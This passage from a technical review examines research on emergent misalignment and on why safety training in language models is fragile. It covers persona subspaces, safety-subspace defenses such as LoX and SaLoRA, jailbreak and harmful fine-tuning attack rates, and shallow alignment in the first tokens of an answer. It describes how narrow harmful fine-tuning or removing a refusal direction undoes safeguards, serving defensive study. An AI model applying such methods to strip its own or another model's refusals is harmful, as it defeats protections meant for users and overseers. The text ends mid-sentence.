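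*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust such reversals are. The researchers alternated harmful and safe financial advice while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At first, 40 safe examples restored good behavior, and a second round of harmful training no longer misaligned the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training misaligned the model again and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

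They also checked whether the direction of rank-one adapters turns sharply during training, which had been reported as a sign of sudden change. The turn appeared in the first phase but not in later ones, and it did not consistently match changes in behavior. These results weaken claims about the speed of misalignment and recovery more than they weaken the evidence from steering experiments, in which researchers changed the activations directly and compared the results with controls.

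### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

Most of these studies found their directions by examining models that were already misaligned. A critic could object that fine-tuning created these directions, or that a search through millions of candidates was bound to find a few that worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids both objections by fixing the directions in advance.

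Nadaf ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the speaker was described. For each of four unrelated fields, Nadaf kept the four directions in which the activations differed most. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. About 82 percent of what the four fields' subspaces shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

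The main experiment removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

| Treatment during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank removed | 27.5% |

Injecting the subspace into the original model, with no fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. Over five increasing doses, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 percent to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any of these doses.

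This is the strongest evidence for the feature view, because the same directions both prevented and produced the behavior, and Nadaf chose them before any misaligned model existed. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for learning that task fell from 0.902 to zero. The removal may therefore have blocked the model's capacity to play any bad character, or even stopped it from learning from the data at all. A model trained on harmless data with the same subspace removed kept its full score, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the score is based on the same alignment grades as the main result.

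The random control is also a weak comparison because it removes very little. A random subspace of four or eight directions contains, on average, less than 0.2 percent of the squared length of a 5,120-entry vector. The persona subspace could contain much more, and removing it would then disturb the model more for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal share. The persona subspace also overlaps considerably with a direction for the model's normal assistant character, but misalignment stayed at zero when Nadaf kept that direction and removed only the rest.

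All of these results come from one 14B model trained with LoRA. Because the model had already been instruction-trained, they don't establish whether the persona subspace came from pretraining or from later training. The subspace also matters less once a model is misaligned. Removing it while the finished model answered questions eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment.

### The update and the feature are not the same

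Nadaf also tried to block the persona subspace in the weights rather than the activations. Preventing weight updates from writing to that subspace left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6 percent of answers compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. In the fine-tuned models, the persona component made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

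Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a similar result, with a cosine of 0.04. In both cases, the behavior depends on a direction in the activations that the update hardly writes to. Later layers presumably convert what the update writes into activity along that direction. A developer who deletes the bad direction from a model's weights to protect it could therefore remove very little of the cause.

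Different harmful updates still have similar effects. In three separately fine-tuned versions of the 14B model, the shifts in activations shared a direction with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Nadaf also cites Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks updates overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. The updates may therefore have more in common with one another than with the persona direction.

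One result from steering during training seems to contradict the feature view. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that pushing a model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice increased misaligned answers in the finished model, from about 24 to 50 percent in a 7B model and from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32B model. Pushing in a random direction did not increase them.

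This could happen even if the feature view is right. Suppose the training data favor an activity of 2 along the direction, and the researchers subtract 3 during training. The weights must then supply 5 to reach 2, and when the subtraction stops, the activity rises to 5. If the researchers instead remove the direction completely, its activity is zero whatever the weights supply, so training doesn't push the weights to supply more.

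For the same reason, a negative result in that study isn't good evidence against the feature view. Pushing models toward misalignment during full fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than ordinary training did. But when researchers supply the activity themselves, the weights don't have to learn it.

Nadaf's measurements at the start of training are a more serious problem. The first step of fine-tuning on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, and its effect was slightly larger than that of the first step on the same code labeled as educational. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two shared, and a first step on ordinary chat data pointed more closely toward misalignment than either. Most of the early movement toward misalignment therefore came from fine-tuning in general, not from the model recognizing a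 malicious author.

### Rank sweeps that point in opposite directions

If an update only has to turn up an existing feature, rank one should often be enough and extra rank should add little. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that extra rank added a lot. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Then they tested it on unrelated images. Misalignment rose steadily from rank 8 to rank 256. In Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code, by contrast, misalignment fell as rank increased:

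| | Gulati and Raval | *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Measure | Average score from 0 to 100, using the worst of three answers | Share of answers that are misaligned |
| Rank 1 | Not tested | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 39.1 | 7.4% |
| Highest rank tested | 71.4 (rank 256) | 1.3% (rank 64) |

The original Gemma model scored 1.4, so rank 8 had already produced more than half of the final effect, and the increase at higher ranks doesn't show that misalignment needs a high rank. Almost all of the remaining increase had occurred by rank 128, where the score was 70.7. The rank 8 score needs some caution because the paper reports exactly the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which only 10 percent of the training data was harmful.

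The higher-rank adapters probably also trained faster, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of rank itself. Gulati and Raval used the same learning rate at every rank and set α equal to the rank, so the factor α/r was always 1. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves each entry of B by roughly the same amount in the first step, whatever the rank. The change in a layer's output is a sum of r rank-one terms, which all push the same way for a given training example. The first step at rank 256 therefore changes the output about 32 times as much as at rank 8.

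The Qwen comparison has a similar weakness. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so the researchers attribute the trend to both rank and how far training had gone. They suggest that a small adapter relies on the existing misalignment feature because it can't easily learn the narrow task otherwise, whereas a larger one can learn to write insecure code directly. This explanation would fit the feature view, but the main sweep used one training run per rank. In the 14B and 7B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

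The result also depends on how the model is tested. On text-only questions, the rank-8 version of Gemma scored 1.2, no higher than the original model did on images, while the rank-128 version scored 41.2. At low rank, the harmful behavior apparently remained tied to images, so a low-rank update did not necessarily produce broad misalignment.

Gulati and Raval also report that ten directions accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variance in activations during misaligned answers, regardless of the adapter's rank. They conclude that misalignment is low-dimensional. But the figure describes the activations as a whole, not just what fine-tuning changed. Activations during ordinary answers might be just as concentrated, so the figure is weak evidence for either view.

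### Where the two views predict different things

Much of the evidence fits both views, because in both, the base weights amplify a small update. Even the use of existing directions is common to both, because training in the linear recurrent model builds its update from activity the untrained network already produces.

The breadth of emergent misalignment more clearly distinguishes steering existing features from the recurrent theory. In that theory, a rank-one update adds the same pattern m whatever the input. But a misaligned language model's bad behavior varies with the question. For example, it recommends crime to someone who needs money and makes sexist claims when asked about gender. One added vector can't contain all of those answers, so the pretrained weights must supply them, which the random base weights in the recurrent theory couldn't do.

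The two views also differ on what happens when the training data change. In the linear recurrent model, the update depends on the task's input and output, so unrelated tasks should produce almost unrelated updates. The feature view predicts that updates will converge on the same features whenever those features help with each task. The transfer from medical to sports advice favors the feature view, but the weak overlaps in the 32B models suggest that the convergence is only partial. Some convergence would also fit the recurrent theory, because language tasks share much of their input and output.

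Teaching a model behavior it did not learn in pretraining would be a sharper test. In the recurrent theory, a low-rank term can create a new stable pattern in a random network, so the behavior need not exist beforehand, and the rank depends on how many variables the task involves. On the feature view, the rank should depend on what the model already knows. Researchers could teach a model two equally simple rules, one familiar from pretraining and one invented for the experiment, and compare the rank and the amount of data each requires. If the invented rule needed much more, that would support the feature view.

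Another test is to vary the strength of the update. The recurrent theory predicts a critical value, while turning up a feature should have a gradual effect. The feature view is less precise here because it gives no formula for how large an update has to be, whereas researchers can use the recurrent theory to calculate the smallest norm that destabilizes a network. The feature view is also hard to refute, because after almost any successful fine-tuning, researchers could look for a direction in the original model with a similar effect. Experiments therefore provide stronger evidence when researchers choose the direction in advance, as Nadaf did, than when they find it afterward.

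Both accounts could be partly right. Pretraining might supply the features, and something like the recurrent theory might describe how strongly the base weights amplify an update that reaches those features.

None of this directly explains why refusals are fragile. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and found that the models were not much more willing to answer them, even though they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Losing safety training and acquiring a malicious character are therefore different changes.

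The feature view could still apply to refusals if the model has a feature for refusing that a small update can turn down. Nadaf points to earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who stopped a model's refusals by removing one direction from its activations and induced refusals by adding it. On this view, a developer who wanted lasting refusals would have to change the harmful behavior that pretraining leaves available, because someone else could still turn down a stronger refusal feature.

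## The case that safety training is not held in a few separate directions

The recurrent theory and the feature view both predict that a few directions govern whether a model refuses. A third view is that small updates can add or remove refusals, but not because they are low-rank. On this view, safety training shares its directions with everything else the model has learned, so almost any further training can disturb it, whatever the update's rank.

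This view is a response to earlier work that looked for a "safety subspace", a small set of directions in the weights responsible for safe behavior. In 2024, Wei and colleagues used activations to find low-rank parts of the weights that were critical for safety. Removing them broke a model's refusals without much damage to its usefulness. Several proposed defenses build on the idea that, if safety has its own subspace, a developer could keep later fine-tuning out of it without losing much performance.

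### Keeping only the top alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety training is held in a few separate directions, using five open Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they computed the alignment update by subtracting the pretrained model's weights from those of the finished chat model. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the write directions of each matrix in this update by strength. If the top k directions are the columns of a matrix U, multiplying a matrix on the left by P = UUᵀ keeps what it writes along those directions and removes the rest.

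The researchers then fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the resulting update ΔW falls within the top alignment directions:

energy-kept ratio = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. For the 2 by 2 matrix M from the first section, the ratio is about 96 percent if the subspace contains only the stronger write direction, (1, −1), and about 4 percent if it contains only the weaker one, (1, 1). A subspace spanning a quarter of the directions would contain about a quarter of the energy of an unrelated update.

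Neither update was concentrated in the top alignment directions. The ratio rose linearly with k for both updates, and random subspaces gave the same line. If harmful fine-tuning worked by reversing safety training along its main directions, the harmful update should have had a high ratio.

The effects on behavior were less even. The table compares chat models that received only the part of an update along the top quarter of the alignment directions with models that received only the part along a randomly chosen quarter. Accuracy is measured on school math problems after math training. Harm is the average grade, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests after harmful training.

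| Model | Accuracy, no update → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm, no update → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
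| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top alignment directions strongly affect any behavior, good or bad, and reflect how the model learns in general. The two smallest models support this well, since the top quarter of directions raised both harm and accuracy more than the random quarter did. In the three larger models, the top quarter raised harm clearly more than the random quarter, but raised accuracy only slightly more. In Llama-2 7B, it produced 36 percent of the full rise in harm, compared with 10 percent for the random quarter. The top directions may therefore have some special connection to safety, although the accuracy gains in the larger models are small enough for noise to hide a difference.

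The result for the smallest subspace in the experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that harmful training reverses safety training. In Llama-2 7B, the top 1 percent of alignment directions, or 40 per matrix, produced only about 4 percent of the full rise in harm, so most of the harm came from changes outside those directions.

Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. This safety training was weak. It lowered the harm score of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the commercial chat model scored 1.74. Its updates may therefore not resemble those of effective safety training.

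### Removing the directions after contaminated training

Customers who fine-tune a developer's model may supply data that is mostly harmless but includes some harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues simulated this with a mixture of 80 percent math problems and 20 percent harmful answers. They then removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, harm should have fallen faster than math accuracy.

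Harm and accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harm fell at about the same rate in both cases. Filtering the update this way therefore reduced harm only when it also removed some of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

The paper's table for this experiment seems to show the effect of keeping the chosen directions rather than removing them, because its scores rise with the number of directions. The results are mixed. In Llama-2 7B, the top half of the directions gave a harm score of 2.15 and an accuracy of 0.25, and a random half gave 2.09 and 0.26. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top half gave a higher harm score than the random half, 1.60 against 1.46, with nearly equal accuracy.

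Scores on a general knowledge test stayed stable throughout, and the models refused no more than about 6 percent of harmless requests, so the projections had not simply broken the models. The researchers also tried projecting at one layer at a time, but this did not separate safety from learning at any of the ten layers they tested. They found the same pattern in a model they trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

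### Comparing updates with one another

Safety could still have its own directions somewhere outside the top of the alignment update. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates in pairs. For each update they took the fewest write directions that held a chosen share of its squared norm. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are those directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, the mode subspace overlap is

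overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, the expected overlap is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the dimension of the full space, so random subspaces of dimensions 10 and 40 in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.01.

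Safety training and harmful training push refusals in opposite directions, so if a safety subspace existed, their updates should share it. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The closest pair was the math and harmful updates in the main comparison, and the math and safety updates in the models with separate safety training.

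Differences in training may explain part of this. The math and harmful updates both came from applying the same short training procedure to the same chat model, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of a different starting model. Sharing a starting model and procedure could make two updates similar whatever their content.

The measure also leaves out read directions. If one update added a vector m on harmful requests and another added the same m on math problems, their overlap would be 1, but a developer could tell them apart perfectly by their read directions. The projection experiments have the same limitation, because P acts only on what an update writes.

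In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts through the models and measured how much the activations in later layers overlapped. Each pair of sets overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the math problems than with the other harmful set. The researchers found no sign of a region that only harmful prompts activate.

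However, two groups of points can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and harmless prompts at (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Both groups span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second number always tells them apart. The result is therefore compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction controls refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that researchers can steer a given model along such a direction. They dispute only the claims that the direction belongs to safety alone and that it stays fixed when the weights change.

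### Strengthening safety along a few directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, built a defense from the same kind of subspace. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B to be safe, using DPO on up to 65,600 examples, and decomposed the weight update. Then they added only its strongest components back to the base weights and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 100 harmful requests whose responses received the most harmful grade.

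Six directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate to 0 percent in the model with the most safety data, and three were enough in the other models, which included versions of Mistral-7B. The first prediction of low-rank theory called for this truncation test, and the prediction passed. The update as a whole, however, was not low-rank. Its ten strongest write directions held only about 15 percent of its squared norm, and the strongest hundred held about 37 percent. The truncation test also measured only attack success, which can't distinguish a refusal from a useless answer.

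The defense, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), extends the safety update along those same directions:

W = W₀ + ΔW + αPΔW

With α = 1.25, the six strongest directions become 2.25 times as strong and the rest of the update stays the same. No further training is necessary. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with and without this change on five datasets:

| Later fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | Attack success with LoX |
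|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that train total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

With LoX, the model could still learn new tasks, reaching 36.5 percent accuracy on math compared with 37.1 percent without it. Extending the update along all its directions gave weaker protection and garbled the output sooner, so the strongest directions mattered more than the rest.

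The protection was less reliable than it looks in the table. The last figure is an average of three runs, which gave 12, 38 and 77 percent. When the Llama model had been trained on only 22,500 safety examples, LoX raised attack success after obedience training from 69.3 to 81.3 percent. A smaller extension (α = 0.5) also raised attack success in the main model, to 97.6 percent. In Mistral, LoX reduced attack success after Alpaca training by only 3 percentage points.

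Strengthening the six directions with LoX also affected more than safety. Before any later fine-tuning, it lowered the main model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. Refusals shrank to replies such as "No such thing", and at α = 1.5 the model began to produce nonsense.

Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting these directions. As evidence, they divide the norm of the part of the total update that lies along the top directions by the norm of the whole update. For the ten strongest directions in the main model, this ratio fell from 0.387 to 0.218 after math training. But the ratio would also fall if math training left those ten directions untouched and only added changes elsewhere. Such an update would produce the same drop if its norm were about 1.5 times that of the safety update. The models that kept more of their original ratio stayed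 safer, but this comparison covers only four models, which also differed in how much safety data they had received.

### Adding refusals with small updates

LoRA experiments provide separate evidence that a few directions are enough to install refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but worse at reasoning. Rank-one LoRA kept their reasoning close to the original level and made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Its safety score was roughly 0.03 lower in the 7B model and comparable in the 14B model.

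Higher ranks did not help. In the 14B model, reasoning declined slowly as the rank rose, and safety fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64. The researchers also tried training only one matrix in each of 16 middle layers of the model's 48. On math and science questions, these 16 rank-one updates balanced safety and reasoning as well as updates in every layer did.

Full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced a very different update, with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and the matrix M has a stable rank of 1.04. At a stable rank of 40, the strongest direction accounts for only 2.5 percent of the update's squared norm. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes, which interfere with reasoning.

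Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a similar contrast in ordinary chat models trained on 4,000 safe responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals:

| Model | Measure | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak success | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| | General knowledge | 70.4% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
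| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak success | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| | General knowledge | 54.5% | 9.3% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreak success | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| | General knowledge | 56.8% | 6.3% | 53.4% |

The low knowledge scores probably do not mean the models forgot what they knew. Guessing on the four-option multiple-choice test would score about 25 percent. The researchers also noticed that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. LoRA's advantage may therefore come partly from stopping before the model learns to refuse everything.

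Mou and colleagues attribute the advantage to LoRA placing safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities. They compared the eight strongest read directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The largest cosine between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The evidence from reasoning models is weaker. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* reports that LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly. Reducing the overlap further gave modest gains on some tasks and a loss on another, so the overlap is at best part of the explanation.

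The two measurements can both be right because one is only the largest cosine and the other covers the entire update. If a direction in the update has a cosine of 0.4 with one in the original weights, 16 percent of its squared length lies along that original direction. If the update direction holds 2 percent of the update's squared length, the match accounts for only 0.3 percent of the total. That match would show up in the largest cosine but would hardly change a measure of the entire update, such as those used for the reasoning models.

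Eight directions are also a small part of a model's abilities. A full-rank matrix responds to every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all of them. A better test is to measure which prompts the update affects. Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models and found that LoRA changed the activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. This suggests that LoRA can make safety training selective even if it does not isolate safety in the weights.

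### Protecting safety during later training

A subspace can also come from activations. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through a model and found the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. Their method, SaLoRA, places a fixed matrix after the adapter that deletes anything the adapter writes along those directions. They compared it with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, an earlier method that uses the alignment update to define its subspace. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16:

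| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA did better than Safe LoRA on every model, which suggests that the source of the subspace matters. Ponkshe and colleagues built their weight subspaces only from updates, so their negative results don't necessarily apply to subspaces built from activations.

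But the protected directions also had other uses. SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions without the special starting values it normally uses to point the adapter toward the new task. With those values, its average accuracy at rank 16 was 62.9 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for LoRA, so a good starting point can make up for the lost directions, at least on these tasks.

The harmful prompts used to build and test SaLoRA came from the same collection, so its protection might not extend to other kinds of harm. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) give a reason for concern in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They applied four published methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety to ten sets of harmful prompts. They could not reproduce the method that selects whole layers. For each of the others, they divided the number of parts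 the method identified with all ten sets by the number it identified with at least one.

This overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case it was 0.01. Excluding parts that also mattered for ordinary tasks lowered it further. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the overlap for the most safety-critical 1 percent of weights dropped from 0.29 to 0.18.

These numbers look low partly because the measure counts a weight as overlapping only if it appears in all ten regions. If 80 percent of each region were common to all ten and the other 20 percent differed each time, the overlap would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. The regions could therefore share a sizable core of weights, but a developer using one set of prompts would not know which weights belonged to it.

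Newer defenses try other ways of separating safety from the rest of what a model learns. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts which inputs an update responds to, so that the update barely changes the layer's output on harmful prompts. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the reverse and keeps safety training away from directions that matter for general abilities. It estimates those directions from gradients on small reference datasets. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety is entangled with other learning in the original weights and rewrites the weights in a form that separates the two better.

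### Potent, sufficient and exclusive

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three different claims as one:

| Claim about a set of directions | How to test it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Potent: changes along them have unusually large effects | Compare them with random directions | True of the top alignment directions for harm, less consistently for math |
| Sufficient: they can produce refusals on their own | Add only those directions to the base model | Three to six per matrix were enough for a 0% attack success rate |
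| Exclusive: they affect nothing except safety | Change them and test other abilities | Math accuracy or helpfulness changed too |

A direction can strongly affect refusals, and be enough to produce them, while also affecting other abilities. Suppose one step along a direction x raises a model's refusal score by 3 and its math score by 2, while one step along y, at right angles to x, raises the math score by 1 and does not change the refusal score. Then x is enough to produce refusals, but deleting x also lowers the math score.

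In this example, it is still possible to change the refusal score without changing the math score. One step along x and two steps back along y raise the refusal score by 3 and leave the math score unchanged. But the combined step is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the step along x alone. Entanglement can thus make a selective change require a longer step without ruling it out. Testing only the strongest directions of an update could miss such combinations.

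Perin and colleagues hold that fine-tuning destroys safety by acting on the few strongest safety directions, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that even the top 40 directions per matrix accounted for little of the harm. The studies used different safety training, so comparing them directly cannot resolve this remaining disagreement. An experiment that would settle it is to fine-tune the LoX model on harmful data and then remove the part of that update along the six safety directions. If Perin and colleagues are right, the model should stay mostly safe.

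Low-rank theory needs directions that are sufficient to control a behavior, but they don't have to be exclusive to it. For example, a rank-one term can control a recurrent network even if other tasks use the same direction. The third view therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the theory a weaker explanation of why safety training is fragile. If harmless training and safety training share potent directions, harmless training could damage refusals regardless of rank.

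### The first few words of an answer

Safety training could also be fragile because of where it acts in an answer, rather than which directions it uses in the weights. Qi and colleagues found that it mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens. Even the base model tends to continue an answer the way it began, so later training would only have to change the opening to undo it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why training might produce this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the base model already gives that token, so there is little left to learn when p is close to 1. A refusal's first word with a probability of 0.05 receives a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 receives a push of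 0.01.

More generally, they prove that if p is above 1 − ε, the gradient of the token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the scores can change with the weights. For ε = 0.0002, the gradient is smaller than 0.02C. If later tokens are this predictable, training mostly changes the opening, and the rest stays close to what the base model would produce.

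Real answers are less predictable. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. As they expected, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions. But they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. Since most tokens in a refusal come after the opening, their combined push could be larger than that of the first few. Later tokens may mainly teach the model wording, which varies from one refusal to the next, so that their pushes partly cancel out, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

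Recent experiments suggest that developers can make safety training reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also better resisted attacks that force the opening of an answer, but resisting those attacks is different from resisting fine-tuning.

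*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it answers. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, rather than mainly in the first tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the answer became safer or less safe accordingly, so safety still depended heavily on one short passage, though a later one.

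Evidence that safety training is shallow is also limited in scope. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as compatible with shallow training in selected models and settings. It adds that finding a few components that control refusals does not show that safety as a whole is only a filter added to the model.

The first-tokens explanation is partly compatible with the low-rank one. Choosing between a refusal and an answer at the start is a simple decision, which could be why a rank-one update is enough to change it. The two explanations differ on how to make refusals last. If the position of the change matters most, training that reaches deeper into the answer should make refusals harder to remove, even when the rank of the safety update stays the same. Researchers could test this by training safety adapters of equal rank on two copies of a model, one only on the openings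 of refusals and the other to recover at any point in an answer, and then fine-tuning both copies on the same harmful data.

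## Are fine-tuning updates low-rank when nothing forces them to be?

LoRA can't test the recurrent theory's prediction that updates will have low functional rank even when every weight is free to change. Recent measurements of full fine-tuning seem to contradict one another. Some researchers report updates of nearly full rank, while others find that one direction per matrix is enough. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "rank" for different quantities.

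### Intrinsic dimension and the origin of LoRA

The idea that fine-tuning needs very little freedom is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the smallest number of values that training has to adjust. They wrote all the weights of a model as one long list,

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z contains d trainable numbers. Each number in z works like a dial that moves all the weights at once in its own random pattern. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90 percent of the score of full fine-tuning.

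RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 adjustable numbers to reach 90 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 at judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. These figures are upper bounds, because the patterns were random and better-chosen ones might need fewer numbers. But the 90 percent threshold is less strict than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5 percent, and a model that reaches it has made only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing at 50 percent.

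Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining continued, although the pretraining data included none of those tasks. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the base model as well as the task, which fits the view that pretraining makes small updates sufficient.

Hu and colleagues drew on this work when they proposed LoRA, and hypothesized that weight changes also have a low "intrinsic rank". This was a further assumption, because the earlier method could produce a full-rank update by training a single number. That number scales a fixed random matrix, and a random square matrix almost always has full rank.

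### Four measures of one update

There are at least four ways to measure how complex an update is. Algebraic rank is the ordinary matrix rank, and functional rank counts only the directions the behavior needs. A third measure is the share of the update's energy, or squared norm, in its strongest directions. The fourth is parameter count, the number of values training has to adjust to produce the behavior.

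The table compares three updates to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. In the middle row, one direction has a singular value of 10 and produces the whole behavior, while the other 999 each have a singular value of 1 and don't affect it.

| Update | Algebraic rank | Energy in the top direction | Functional rank | Trained numbers that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column times one row | 1 | 100% | 1 | 2,000 |
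| One strong direction and 999 weak, irrelevant ones | 1,000 | 9.1% | 1 | 2,000 |
| One adjustable number times the identity matrix | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000, if the behavior needs every direction | 1 |

Even measures of energy can disagree. The stable rank of the middle update is about 11. Another common measure, effective rank, starts from each direction's share of the energy, pᵢ, and is defined as

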